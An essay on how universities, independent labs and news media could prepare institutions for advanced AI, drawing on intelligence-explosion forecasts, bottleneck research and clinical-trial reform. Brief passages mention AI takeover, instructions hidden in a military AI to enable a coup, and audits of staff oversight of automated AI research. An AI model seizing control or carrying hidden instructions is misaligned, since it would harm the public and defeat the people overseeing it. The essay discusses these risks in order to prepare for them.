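# The role of universities, research labs and media in preparing for advanced AI

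## The question, and the institutions it concerns

Preparing society for advanced AI means working out in advance how laws, organisations and people will cope with AI systems much more capable than today's. This is separate from building such systems and from making them safe. In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White find concrete and ambitious plans for both tasks, but "little more than a gesture" toward the institutions that would have to absorb the results. Some writers want universities, independent research labs and news media to fill that gap. Others think this work is premature or misdirected, or would rather slow AI down.

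Drug developers, for example, now use AI to propose molecules that might treat a disease, and the proposals come faster than anyone can test them. Phase 1 of a drug trial checks mainly whether the body tolerates the drug, Phase 2 whether it helps patients, and Phase 3 whether it beats the alternatives in a larger group. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by the consultancy BCG in which 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules got through Phase 1, well above the historical norm. About 40 percent got through Phase 2, which is close to the rate before AI, though the sample was small. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade and that very few of the medicines have moved beyond Phase 2. This is partly because any drug takes years to develop.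 Still, as of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had fully approved none of them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

Money alone will not clear the queue because, as Pearlman notes, more funding does not create more patients or trial sites. Testing itself would also have to change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, ask what obstacles there are to testing drugs by computer simulation and how regulators might rethink their procedures. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* compares the problem to London's housing shortage, where planning rules and local opposition hold back builders who have known for centuries how to build a house.

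Someone has to find out which parts of a trial protect patients and which only take time, draft rules that reflect the difference, and persuade the public that the new rules are safe. An AI company is badly placed to do this because it does not write the rules for trials, and if it sells to drug developers, it stands to gain from looser rules. A regulator could do some of it, but only if someone had already done the research. The question is who should work this out before the queue gets longer.

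### What the terms mean

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do, but writers set the threshold in different places. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, counts a system as AGI once it reaches at least the median person's performance on a very broad set of cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects several rival definitions. One requires that machines can do most human professions as well as a typical person. Another draws on psychology and uses tests of ten mental abilities, including memory and reasoning. A third is based on measurable impact across whole economies or societies rather than on abilities. A forecast of "AGI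 by 2030" could therefore mean that a machine will have passed a battery of tests by then, or that daily life will already have changed, and a university would plan its courses differently in each case.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey of experts first published in 2016, repeats Bostrom's similar definition: an intellect that thinks far better than people do in almost every field they care about. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a superintelligence to outperform groups of thousands of human experts working together for years, so a machine that outperformed every living scientist individually might not qualify.

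AI is usually expected to get that far through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its more capable successors. If each generation speeds up work on the next, capability could grow far faster than it ever has, in a period called an intelligence explosion. Automated research would not necessarily lead to one, as MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If the first AI researchers double the performance of the next generation, but that generation improves its successor only 1.5 times, and the gains keep shrinking, progress speeds up briefly and then slows. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the results, many times over. MacAskill and Moorhouse give about even odds that improvements in software alone would sustain such a loop. Genewein and colleagues add that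 physical limits would also slow progress, because training runs and experiments take time, chips and energy however good the researcher is.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that its developers or users intend. Whose aims count is open to dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that the word can refer to the intentions and values of a developer, a user, a particular community or society as a whole. Weyl and colleagues argue that even a perfectly aligned system could cause serious harm in democracies, economies and legal systems that are not ready for it. In a milder case, an AI does just what its users want, but patients still wait because the clinical trial system cannot keep up with new drugs.

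Preparation is work that people do before an obstacle arrives so that a response is ready. It can produce research, draft rules, tools, trained people or agreements. The obstacle is often a bottleneck, the step that limits how fast a whole process can go, as clinical trials do in drug development.

### How capable AI is in December 2026

AI now outperforms skilled people on many tasks whose answers can be checked, but does worse on tasks whose answers are hard to judge. Genewein and colleagues report that in 2026 AI converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them, and produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released internal data on models that had begun to help build their own successors.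 The same month, Weyl and colleagues report, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and within hours Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues reported the first results from tests of whether AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, can do open-ended AI research, which has no predefined answer to aim at. Expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. Whether today's systems already count as advanced AI depends a good deal on how much intellectual work one considers open-ended.

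### Universities, independent research labs and news media

AI companies have the models, the computing power and the closest view of how people use AI. Weyl and colleagues point out that developers can see in detail how AI is reshaping work, while the public agencies that retrain workers lack both the data and the means to analyse it. Any institution outside the companies starts with that disadvantage, so it needs to contribute something the companies lack.

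Faster drug trials are a problem for pharmacologists, statisticians, lawyers, economists and ethicists, and a large university employs all of them. Genewein and colleagues, writing from inside an AI company, call preparation a "massively interdisciplinary endeavor". Tenure, a permanent post that an employer cannot easily end over unwelcome findings, lets a scholar spend ten years on a question with no commercial value, or contradict an industry in public. Universities are also now teaching the people who will run regulators, courts and hospitals in the 2030s, and MacAskill and Moorhouse count human training among the things that have to start years ahead. Some of this work has begun. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Economics of Transformative AI* examines what AGI would do to wages, skills and firms, and says that understanding of AI's economic effects lags behind the money going into the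 technology.

Independent research labs study AI but do not sell AI models. They include non-profits, think tanks, and evaluators, which test what models can do. Their staff have no product to protect and none of a university department's teaching or other duties, so they can work on one problem full time. A small lab can also change direction quickly. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a non-profit called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They built its whole agenda around measuring AI progress and studying what slows or spoils its effects on society.

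News media reach a larger audience than any research group can, and their reporters' job is to find out what powerful organisations would prefer to keep quiet. MacAskill and Moorhouse call on investigative journalists to expose bad behaviour by AI companies and politicians and to point out who is acting responsibly. Journalists can also do the more modest work of checking claims against evidence. When supporters of AI argued in September 2026 that slowing its development would delay life-saving medicines, Primack and Rychlewski, two reporters at the news site Axios, compared the argument with the clinical trial record and found little to support it so far.

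Journalists and academics have taken part in this sort of adjustment before. Weyl and colleagues point to the Progressive Era, the period of American reform around 1900, when reporters such as Ida Tarbell exposed the abuses of large corporations, social scientists at the University of Wisconsin brought research into government, and politicians passed laws in response to the pressure. This precedent supports the claim that these institutions can matter, but it is weaker support for preparing in advance, because the reformers were responding to monopolies that already existed.

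There is also no clear line between the companies and everyone else. Weyl and White work at Microsoft, and their co-author Evans holds a chair at the University of Chicago and is a researcher at Google. Several of the Google DeepMind paper's writers have university posts. A scholar's independence depends on who pays for the work and who controls the data, and a listed affiliation doesn't reliably show either.

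### Three questions and four views

Arguments about advanced AI often treat three questions as one: whether anyone should prepare now, whether universities, independent research labs and news media should be the ones to do it, and what they should prepare. Answering yes to either of the first two leaves the other questions open.

Whether to start now depends on how soon the obstacles might come, how long it takes to build a response, and how much effort would be wasted if they never come. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare early preparation to home insurance, which has to be bought before a fire starts. Many people who don't forecast an intelligence explosion also want to start now. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that in July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI experts, including 17 Nobel laureates, agreed that work should begin immediately on the incentives, safeguards and institutions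 needed to steer AI to society's benefit. The agreement does not specify who should do this work.

The question is whether universities, research labs and media are suited to the job. Some of what MacAskill and Moorhouse propose is clearly work for governments, such as spreading data centres across democratic countries or letting civil servants use the most powerful models. A newspaper can report on such measures and a law faculty can draft them, but neither can carry them out. Someone could therefore accept the whole case for preparing and still think professors and reporters should have a minor part in it. Weyl and colleagues think no sector can manage alone, and want coalitions across sectors.

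Institutions also have to choose what to prepare, and people who agree on everything else can disagree about this. A philosophy department that follows MacAskill and Moorhouse might work on what rights to give digital beings, while a medical school that follows Kapoor and colleagues would more likely work on trials. Even within one field, some work is worth doing early and some is not. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that if AI will soon speed up the search for new drugs, extra money for searching by hand buys little today. Changing how regulators approve drugs could take years of negotiation regardless of what the software can do, which is a reason to start sooner.

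Four broad views compete over the answers.

- Some would prepare before superintelligence arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to force a rapid run of "grand challenges", their term for consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions, and hold that for some of these the chance to act well will close early.
- Others would remove bottlenecks and reform institutions. Kapoor and colleagues take AI to be transformative but expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and they put special weight on resilience, society's ability to limit, absorb and recover from harm.
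- Others again would wait, or slow AI first, either because they favour deferral, which means leaving most problems until more capable AI can help solve them, or because they think institutions need time that only slower development can give.
- Sceptics reject the premise, and would have institutions deal with the AI that exists and the harms it does now, because they find superintelligence too unlikely or too ill-defined to plan around.

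People do not always hold only one of these positions. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose slowing the intelligence explosion, among other things, and accept deferring problems that will come late, such as nanotechnology. Kapoor and colleagues think AI executives who promise a century of progress in a few years resemble the critics who most want to stop them, because both treat the machines' capability as what decides what happens to everyone else.

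## The case for preparing before superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse foresee grand challenges arising from AI producing a great deal of new technology in very little time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the supply of researchers, which grows by about 4 percent a year, limits how fast technology improves. If AI could do the thinking that research requires, that supply would grow as fast as AI does.

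### From more research to a century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who could make the same contribution. In early 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the stock of chips for running models was growing about 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends would let AI companies run 25 times as many equally able models each year as the year before. This 2,400 percent increase is 600 times the 4 percent growth in human research effort. The calculation assumes that research contributions rise in proportion to the number of models, which MacAskill and Moorhouse say is debatable.

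Fast growth matters little while AI contributes little, so the argument depends on AI reaching parity, the point at which AI systems can together do almost all the thinking in research. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider parity likely within two decades and possible well within one. Their evidence in 2025 was mostly test scores, and they acknowledged that test problems, unlike real research, are tidy and come with quick feedback. The evidence is now stronger for AI research itself. Chan, Winter and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that tentative extrapolations suggest AI will be able to carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

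MacAskill and Moorhouse then describe two scenarios for the decade after parity. In the conservative one, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and AI does not accelerate its own improvement.

| Growth after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | none | 2 times a year |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5 times a year | 5 times a year |
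| Chips for running models | 2 times a year | 2.5 times a year |
| AI research effort | 5 times a year | 25 times a year |
| AI research effort after ten years | 10 million times | 100 trillion times |

More research effort does not bring proportionally more progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work and make the easy discoveries first. To allow for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard economic model:

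growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. Doubling research effort speeds up progress by only about 68 percent, while doubling the level of technology cuts the pace to about a fifth. For technology to advance ten times as fast as it does now, research effort would have to jump 21.5-fold at once and then grow by 40 percent a year, a roughly 600-fold increase over ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse round this up to 1,000 and multiply by ten to allow for laboratories and physical experiments. The resulting 10,000-fold requirement is well below the ten-million-fold increase in their conservative scenario.

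### How much rests on the growth estimates

The thousandfold margin depends on the choice of model. The formula above assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of anything else. But some experiments have to follow one another, as the phases of a drug trial do, and extra researchers cannot shorten the wait. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse account for this with a model in which the returns to extra researchers shrink much faster. The same ten-million-fold increase then makes technology grow about 13 times as fast as today, and fitting a century of progress into a decade requires ten times. The estimate of 13 also doesn't allow for discoveries getting harder to make. They concede that on this model the case "no longer seems clear". The forecast therefore depends more on how much of research consists of waiting for results than on the number of AI researchers.

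MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly reply that overall progress is an average, so the slowest field does not hold back the rest. Mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could provide a century's worth of advances even if medicine made no progress. This is a fair point about the total, but a decade in which software advanced rapidly while factories and hospitals barely changed would raise fewer of the problems they want people to prepare for.

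Some economists doubt that the fast fields can speed up growth in the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that "weak links", the tasks that machines do badly, restrain growth however good machines become at everything else. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), they estimate that economic output would be only 4 percent higher by 2040. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts this with a model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can still explode if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

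Forecasters are cautious too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon compress six years of AI progress into two. They put it at 18 percent, even supposing that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a tenfold acceleration of technology in general is more likely than not, but only once AI has reached parity with humans across research, which is a more demanding condition.

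The case for preparing does not depend entirely on winning this argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, in their summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, that the accelerated decade does not require recursive self-improvement. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may hasten the risks while delaying the benefits, because damage to one link can break a whole chain. Someone with an AI that was superhuman only at programming could hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Preparing for such attacks makes sense even if growth stays ordinary, though other preparations, such as settling property rights in the asteroid belt, are much less urgent without the accelerated decade.

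### Decisions that do not speed up

To show what such a decade might be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a much riskier decision.

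The danger of accelerating technological progress is that some things, above all people, would keep their old pace. If everything accelerated equally, history would take the same course, only sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a closer comparison is a century in which technology developed as it really did but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Institutions also follow fixed timetables. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its Phase 3 results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring the agency to give at least 15 days' public notice. Such a rule could be changed before the next emergency. Other delays are physical. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads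 by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into each recipient.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to improve decisions a good deal, but cabinets and parliaments would still have to understand the advice, trust it and agree on what to do.

### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse list the following challenges, and add that the list is incomplete.

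- **AI takeover:** AI systems whose goals conflict with people's gain control.
- **Highly destructive technologies:** new pathogens, swarms of insect-sized armed drones, far larger nuclear arsenals.
- **Concentration of power:** a country, a company or even one person comes to dominate everyone else.
- **Value lock-in:** a regime uses AI to make its values permanent.
- **AI agents and digital minds:** societies must decide who answers for an AI agent's actions, and whether some AI systems deserve moral consideration.
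- **Space governance:** countries and companies compete for resources beyond Earth.
- **New competitive pressures:** those who neglect safety or ethics overtake those who do not.
- **Epistemic disruption:** AI changes how people reason and what they believe, for better or worse.
- **Abundance:** great new wealth might benefit everyone or only a few.
- **Unknown unknowns:** discoveries nobody has imagined bring problems of their own.

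In an online discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Greg Colbourn argued that no one has shown superintelligence can be controlled even in principle, so AI takeover is the default outcome and preventing it should come before everything else. Moorhouse replied with an example in which a pessimist puts the chance of takeover at 60 percent and an optimist puts it at 1 percent. Work against takeover matters 60 times as much to the pessimist. Other preparation helps only if there is no takeover, which the pessimist thinks has a 40 percent chance and the optimist a 99 percent chance, so the pessimist should still value it about 0.4 times as highly as the optimist does. This answers moderate pessimists, but it does little to answer Colbourn, who puts the chance of takeover at about 90 percent, or anyone who thinks the only remedy is not to build superintelligence.

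Concentration of power shows most clearly why timing matters. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and they can refuse orders or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an automated army and civil service would remove that check, because a ruler could build both to obey without question. A plotter might also hide instructions in a military AI system bought by an unsuspecting elected government. More capable AI developed later could not easily undo such a coup, because the people who carried it out would control that AI.

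Several safeguards could be prepared in advance. Developers can write down how an AI should behave when a president gives an order that may violate the constitution, including how sure it must be before it refuses. Rival countries could agree to share the benefits of superintelligence while neither knows which will get there first. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources is worth more to a government than a 20 percent chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to share. They admit that making the promise credible would be very hard, so the written rules for AI behaviour are much closer to something a lawyer or philosopher could draft this year.

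AI could make people too easy to persuade, or too hard. It could give anyone the equivalent of a large team of skilled lobbyists and marketers, and persuade many people of falsehoods. Or people who know this might stop listening to arguments altogether, and reject sound advice when they most need it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the overall effect on public reasoning to be positive. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent for a couple of months. However, propagandists could use the same ability to change minds just as effectively as fact-checkers.

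Tools that people already have grounds to trust could be ready before superintelligence arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that good evidence is often easy to find, but few people use or believe fact-checking organisations. MacAskill and Moorhouse see more promise in Community Notes, which adds written context to viral posts on the social network X and relies partly on users' votes. An AI fact-checker or forecaster could earn trust in a similar way, by making judgements that people can later compare with what happened. Such a record takes years to build, so work has to begin well before a crisis.

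### General measures and a trigger point

Because nobody can foresee every challenge, MacAskill and Moorhouse put much of their hope in better decision-making in general. They want developers to start building AI tools that check arguments in real time, make forecasts, and inform politicians about important issues, and they want public servants to be able to use these tools. In March 2025, American and British officials working on sensitive matters could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models. Governments could revise their purchasing and privacy rules, negotiate confidentiality agreements with AI companies, and train staff before a crisis.

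Gradual change makes it hard for governments to agree that an emergency has begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest deciding in advance on a trigger point that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as when AI has automated half of machine-learning researchers' labour. In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, MacAskill (2026) proposes that once a panel of experts confirms that AI has crossed such a threshold, the United States pause work on the most advanced AI for a month and hold an international convention on how to govern what comes next.

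Whether AI does half of researchers' labour depends on what one counts. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 percent of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, and that in August it completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic passed the halfway mark some time ago by the first measure, but is only about halfway to it by the second. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more direct indicators, including how researchers divide their time and how research spending splits between people and equipment. Much of this information exists only inside the companies.

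Better figures on automation would still need to be tied to some action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of automation, but neither has proposed a level at which it would limit the work. The paper recommends auditing how well staff understand the research that AI is doing for them. If the main worry is that people are losing control of the process, the results of these audits would be a more useful trigger for limits than a percentage.

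### Acting on the list under uncertainty

Some of these proposals are specific enough to start work on now. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to reach major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. A space lawyer could draft a clause requiring broad international consent for missions beyond the solar system, and would know roughly when to submit it. Reforming officials' access to AI is similarly concrete because it involves changing particular rules.

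Other proposals mostly name a goal. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to empower responsible decision-makers but do not explain who would judge which ones are responsible, or how to keep that judgement from becoming partisan. They say the most important work on digital minds now is researching which rights would be desirable and under what conditions. The list is more useful as a guide to what to research than as a plan, and Forethought, the research organisation that published it, has used it to set its own agenda.

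MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that an intelligence explosion may never come. Progress could stall, and AI could turn out to be only as important as the personal computer. They still think preparing is worthwhile, because much of the preparation would waste little money or effort if it proved unnecessary. Their argument is convincing for training officials, testing forecasting tools and drafting treaties, which would also be useful with today's AI. It is less convincing for a month's pause or for moving data centres, where a false alarm would be expensive. Studying digital rights takes few resources, but granting them too early could do harm, since MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that some would make an AI takeover easier.

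## The case for removing bottlenecks and reforming institutions

Officials who know how to use AI, and forecasting tools with a track record, would be worth having even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. Kapoor and colleagues build their approach around measures of this kind. STABL, their non-profit, starts from four theses:

- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could benefit society broadly.
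- The speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation more than AI's capabilities will.
- Existing institutions keep society stable in a turbulent period, but they need serious reform to go on serving their purpose.
- Society needs many defences against AI's risks. Alignment is only one of them, and resilience is the most neglected.

The second and third theses are in tension. If institutions both slow AI down and keep society stable, removing a delay may also make society less stable. Much of the difficulty is in telling which delays are worth keeping.

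Kapoor and colleagues sort views on AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capable model and any effect on people's lives. Technological determinists take only the potential seriously. They expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles, so they see little reason to study them. Defenders of the status quo understand the bottlenecks well, but treat existing professions and procedures as fixed and want the technology to fit them. Kapoor and colleagues grant that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal, as they think it has for opponents of self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They place STABL among those who take both AI's potential and the bottlenecks seriously, a position they say few people hold.

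This position may have more supporters than the chart suggests. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion, yet they worry largely that parliaments and regulators will not speed up along with the technology. *Preparing for Launch*, from the American think tank Institute for Progress, describes an effort to work out which technologies the United States should build, and in what order, so that AI's benefits come sooner and defences are ready in time.

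The first of STABL's four research directions is measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. Most existing tests use tasks that are easy to check, so Kapoor and colleagues plan to run longer, open-ended tests, like the one in which reviewers rejected the agents' papers, and repeat them as models improve. The other three directions are measuring particular benefits and harms, studying disruption in labour markets and elsewhere, and proposing ways to strengthen resilience and reform institutions.

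### What has changed since 2025

The approach grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades as people found ways to use them. They argued that inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people to adopt the products each have their own speed limit. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. The gains came once they had rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

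Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay treats drug testing as one of the hard limits on how fast AI can add to human knowledge, because experiments on people put them at risk. They wrote that societies "probably will not (and should not)" let such experiments multiply rapidly for the sake of AI development. By November 2026 they and Bommasani were asking how to make drug testing faster. The two positions are compatible, since a trial can get shorter without putting more people at risk, but the main aim has shifted from explaining why AI's effects would come slowly to speeding up the good ones.

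They also give recursive self-improvement more attention. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, and considered the speed of progress in methods "not directly relevant" to AI's effects on society. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers in July, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones.

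Narayanan pointed out that the term could mean anything from a model suggesting many small changes to its own design, with a program keeping those that work, to AI replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. Narayanan argued that recursive self-improvement would not automatically produce superintelligence, because much of what people expect from superintelligence, such as a cure for cancer, also depends on clinical trials and other things that no AI company controls. Four months later, STABL put early warning of recursive self-improvement first on its agenda. The exception that Narayanan allowed is important because, if self-improving AI did break the historical pattern, the decades that electrification took would be a poor guide to how long institutions have.

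STABL's founders are not reassuring about catastrophic risks either. In *AI as Normal Technology*, undated slides based on the essay, Narayanan answered the question of how prepared society is with "We have work to do but we're on track." That is hard to reconcile with calling resilience, the essay's main defence against such risks, the most neglected defence.

### Why faster discovery is not enough

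Kapoor and colleagues start their analysis from the objection that superintelligence won't rapidly cure nearly all diseases because clinical trials take years. A sceptic may think this objection settles the matter. A hypothetical example shows what is at stake. Suppose a drug takes 4 years to discover and 8 years to test.

| Illustrative case | Discovery | Trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years |
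| Discovery ten times faster | 0.4 years | 8 years | 8.4 years |
| Trials twice as fast | 4 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| Both | 0.4 years | 4 years | 4.4 years |

If discovery takes 4 years and trials take 8, making discovery ten times faster saves 3.6 years, while halving the trials saves 4. Even with instant discovery, the total cannot fall below 8 years unless the trials get shorter. Better AI strengthens the case for reforming trials, because halving them cuts the total by 33 percent at the current speed of discovery but by 48 percent once discovery is ten times faster. Narayanan finds a similar limit in programming. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work before AI, so even if AI did that part instantly, the other two-thirds would remain.

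This calculation covers one successful drug, but most drugs that enter trials fail. If AI proposed candidates that failed less often, companies would spend fewer years testing drugs that don't work, and patients would benefit even without reform. If AI mostly proposed more candidates of the same quality, they would compete for the same trial patients and hospitals, and the wait could grow beyond 8 years.

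### Redesigning trials

To halve the length of trials, reformers would need to know how the time is spent. During part of it, doctors give patients the drug and watch what happens. During the rest, researchers negotiate contracts with hospitals, apply to ethics committees, search for eligible patients and wait for a regulator's decision. If each part took four of the eight years, again for illustration, reformers would have to eliminate all of the administration, recruitment and waiting, or shorten the observation too.

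It is safer to start with reforms that cut administration and waiting but leave the standard of proof unchanged. Hospitals taking part in the same trial can accept one ethics committee's decision instead of each holding its own review. Regulators can examine results as they arrive instead of waiting for a complete file. Researchers who study one disease can maintain a permanent network of hospitals and compare several drugs with a single control group of patients who receive the existing treatment. Each new drug then needs fewer volunteers, and researchers don't have to set up a new trial from scratch.

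Shortening observation is riskier. Researchers can measure an early sign of success, such as whether a tumour shrinks, instead of waiting to see how long patients live, but some drugs shrink tumours without prolonging life. They might also replace some testing with computer simulation, as Kapoor and colleagues suggest. Simulations rely on what scientists already know about the body, so they are likely to be least reliable for drugs that work in a new way. Regulators could ask companies to submit predictions before ordinary trials begin, then compare them with the results to see how far to trust simulations, though building up such a record would take years.

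Some drug harms are too rare to detect reliably in small trials. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 300 people has about a 26 percent chance of including at least one case. With 3,000 people, the chance is about 95 percent. More capable AI does not remove the need for large numbers of patients unless it can predict the harm some other way. A faster approval system would therefore still need either large trials or close monitoring after approval, with a regulator able to withdraw the drug quickly.

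Other safeguards should stay too, and none of them accounts for much of the eight years. Patients need to know the risks before they agree to take part. Random assignment to the new drug or the comparison treatment stops researchers from giving the drug to the healthiest patients, and a measure of success chosen beforehand stops a company from picking whichever result looks best. A committee independent of the manufacturer needs the power to stop a trial that is harming people.

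### Resilience against AI's risks

Slow adoption offers little protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) and propose resilience as the answer.

Developers may fail to align an AI model, and someone may find a way to misuse even an aligned one. Resilience protects the things that an attack would damage, so it can work whether the attack comes from a misaligned AI, a criminal using an aligned one, or a person with no AI at all.

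One measure is to use AI to test the security of hospitals, schools and power grids. A hospital, for example, could permit a tester to have a model search its computer systems for flaws, then repair them before an attacker finds them. Kapoor and Narayanan would also extend bug bounties, payments to people who report security flaws, beyond the products of technology companies. They are encouraged by earlier automated tools, which were free for anyone to use and could search for flaws on a scale that no person could match. Those tools became central to defence, partly because defenders had deeper access to their own systems. However, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier advances in attack caused damage before defences caught up, and that 15-year-olds could once bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. A list of a hundred flaws is also of little use to a small hospital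 that lacks the staff to repair them.

A second measure is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Someone trying to make a dangerous virus may need to buy pieces of its genetic material from a manufacturer. The manufacturer can compare each order with known dangerous sequences, check who the customer is, and refuse or report a suspicious request. A buyer who is refused still lacks the material, even if an AI has explained how to make the virus. Screening works well only if nearly all manufacturers do it, because a customer refused by one company can try another. Kapoor and Narayanan also want trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in these defences.

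In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience measures into four groups. They call three of them "no regret" policies, meaning that they would help however AI develops. Examples include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts in government and setting up early-warning systems. The fourth group includes releasing AI models that anyone can download, which would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend it cautiously for now. A reader who thinks AI takeover is likely could therefore support most of their programme but oppose this part.

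Resilience also works better against harms that society can survive and learn from, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, than against a successful takeover by a hostile superintelligence, from which nobody would recover. It takes more government effort than restricting a few AI companies, because legislators have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and many local organisations have to act. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is not good at this kind of work and that its record on resilience has so far been underwhelming. Their preferred defence therefore depends on reforming some of the institutions that would have to provide it.

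### How widely others share the view

A canvass by Elon University in the United States appears to show broad support for preparing institutions. In *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) report that 82 percent of respondents expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years. Asked how resilient most people would be in adjusting to that role, 45 percent answered "a little" or "not at all". Resilience here means people's ability to adapt, which is narrower than what Kapoor and Narayanan mean by it. Anderson and Rainie also write that the vast majority wanted a coordinated "resilience infrastructure" led by institutions.

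These figures do not show what experts in general think. The university invited more than 4,000 people, about half of whom it had identified in earlier studies, and encouraged them to share the link. Only 386 people answered any part of the canvass, and about 330 to 360 answered each multiple-choice question. Of the 269 who gave a location, 62 percent were in North America. People already worried about AI's effects on society may also have been more likely to reply.

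The evidence on institutions is weaker still, because none of the published multiple-choice questions covered them. Anderson and Rainie based their conclusion about institutions on written answers, with some help from language models in identifying themes, and 135 of the 386 respondents wrote nothing. Those who expected a larger role for AI were also asked "What actions must we take right now" to strengthen resilience, which gave them little encouragement to say that action could wait. The canvass shows that many informed people want institutions to prepare, but it doesn't show that most experts do.

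Weyl and colleagues call preparing society "reverse alignment" and say that only a tiny fraction of spending goes to it, but give no figure. They also claim that "there is little discussion about preparing society to absorb these systems". The canvass alone produced some 300 pages of discussion, so this claim is more convincing if it is about detailed plans. Many of the canvass's recommendations, such as forging international treaties and teaching "existential literacy", are far less detailed than a draft treaty or a lesson plan.

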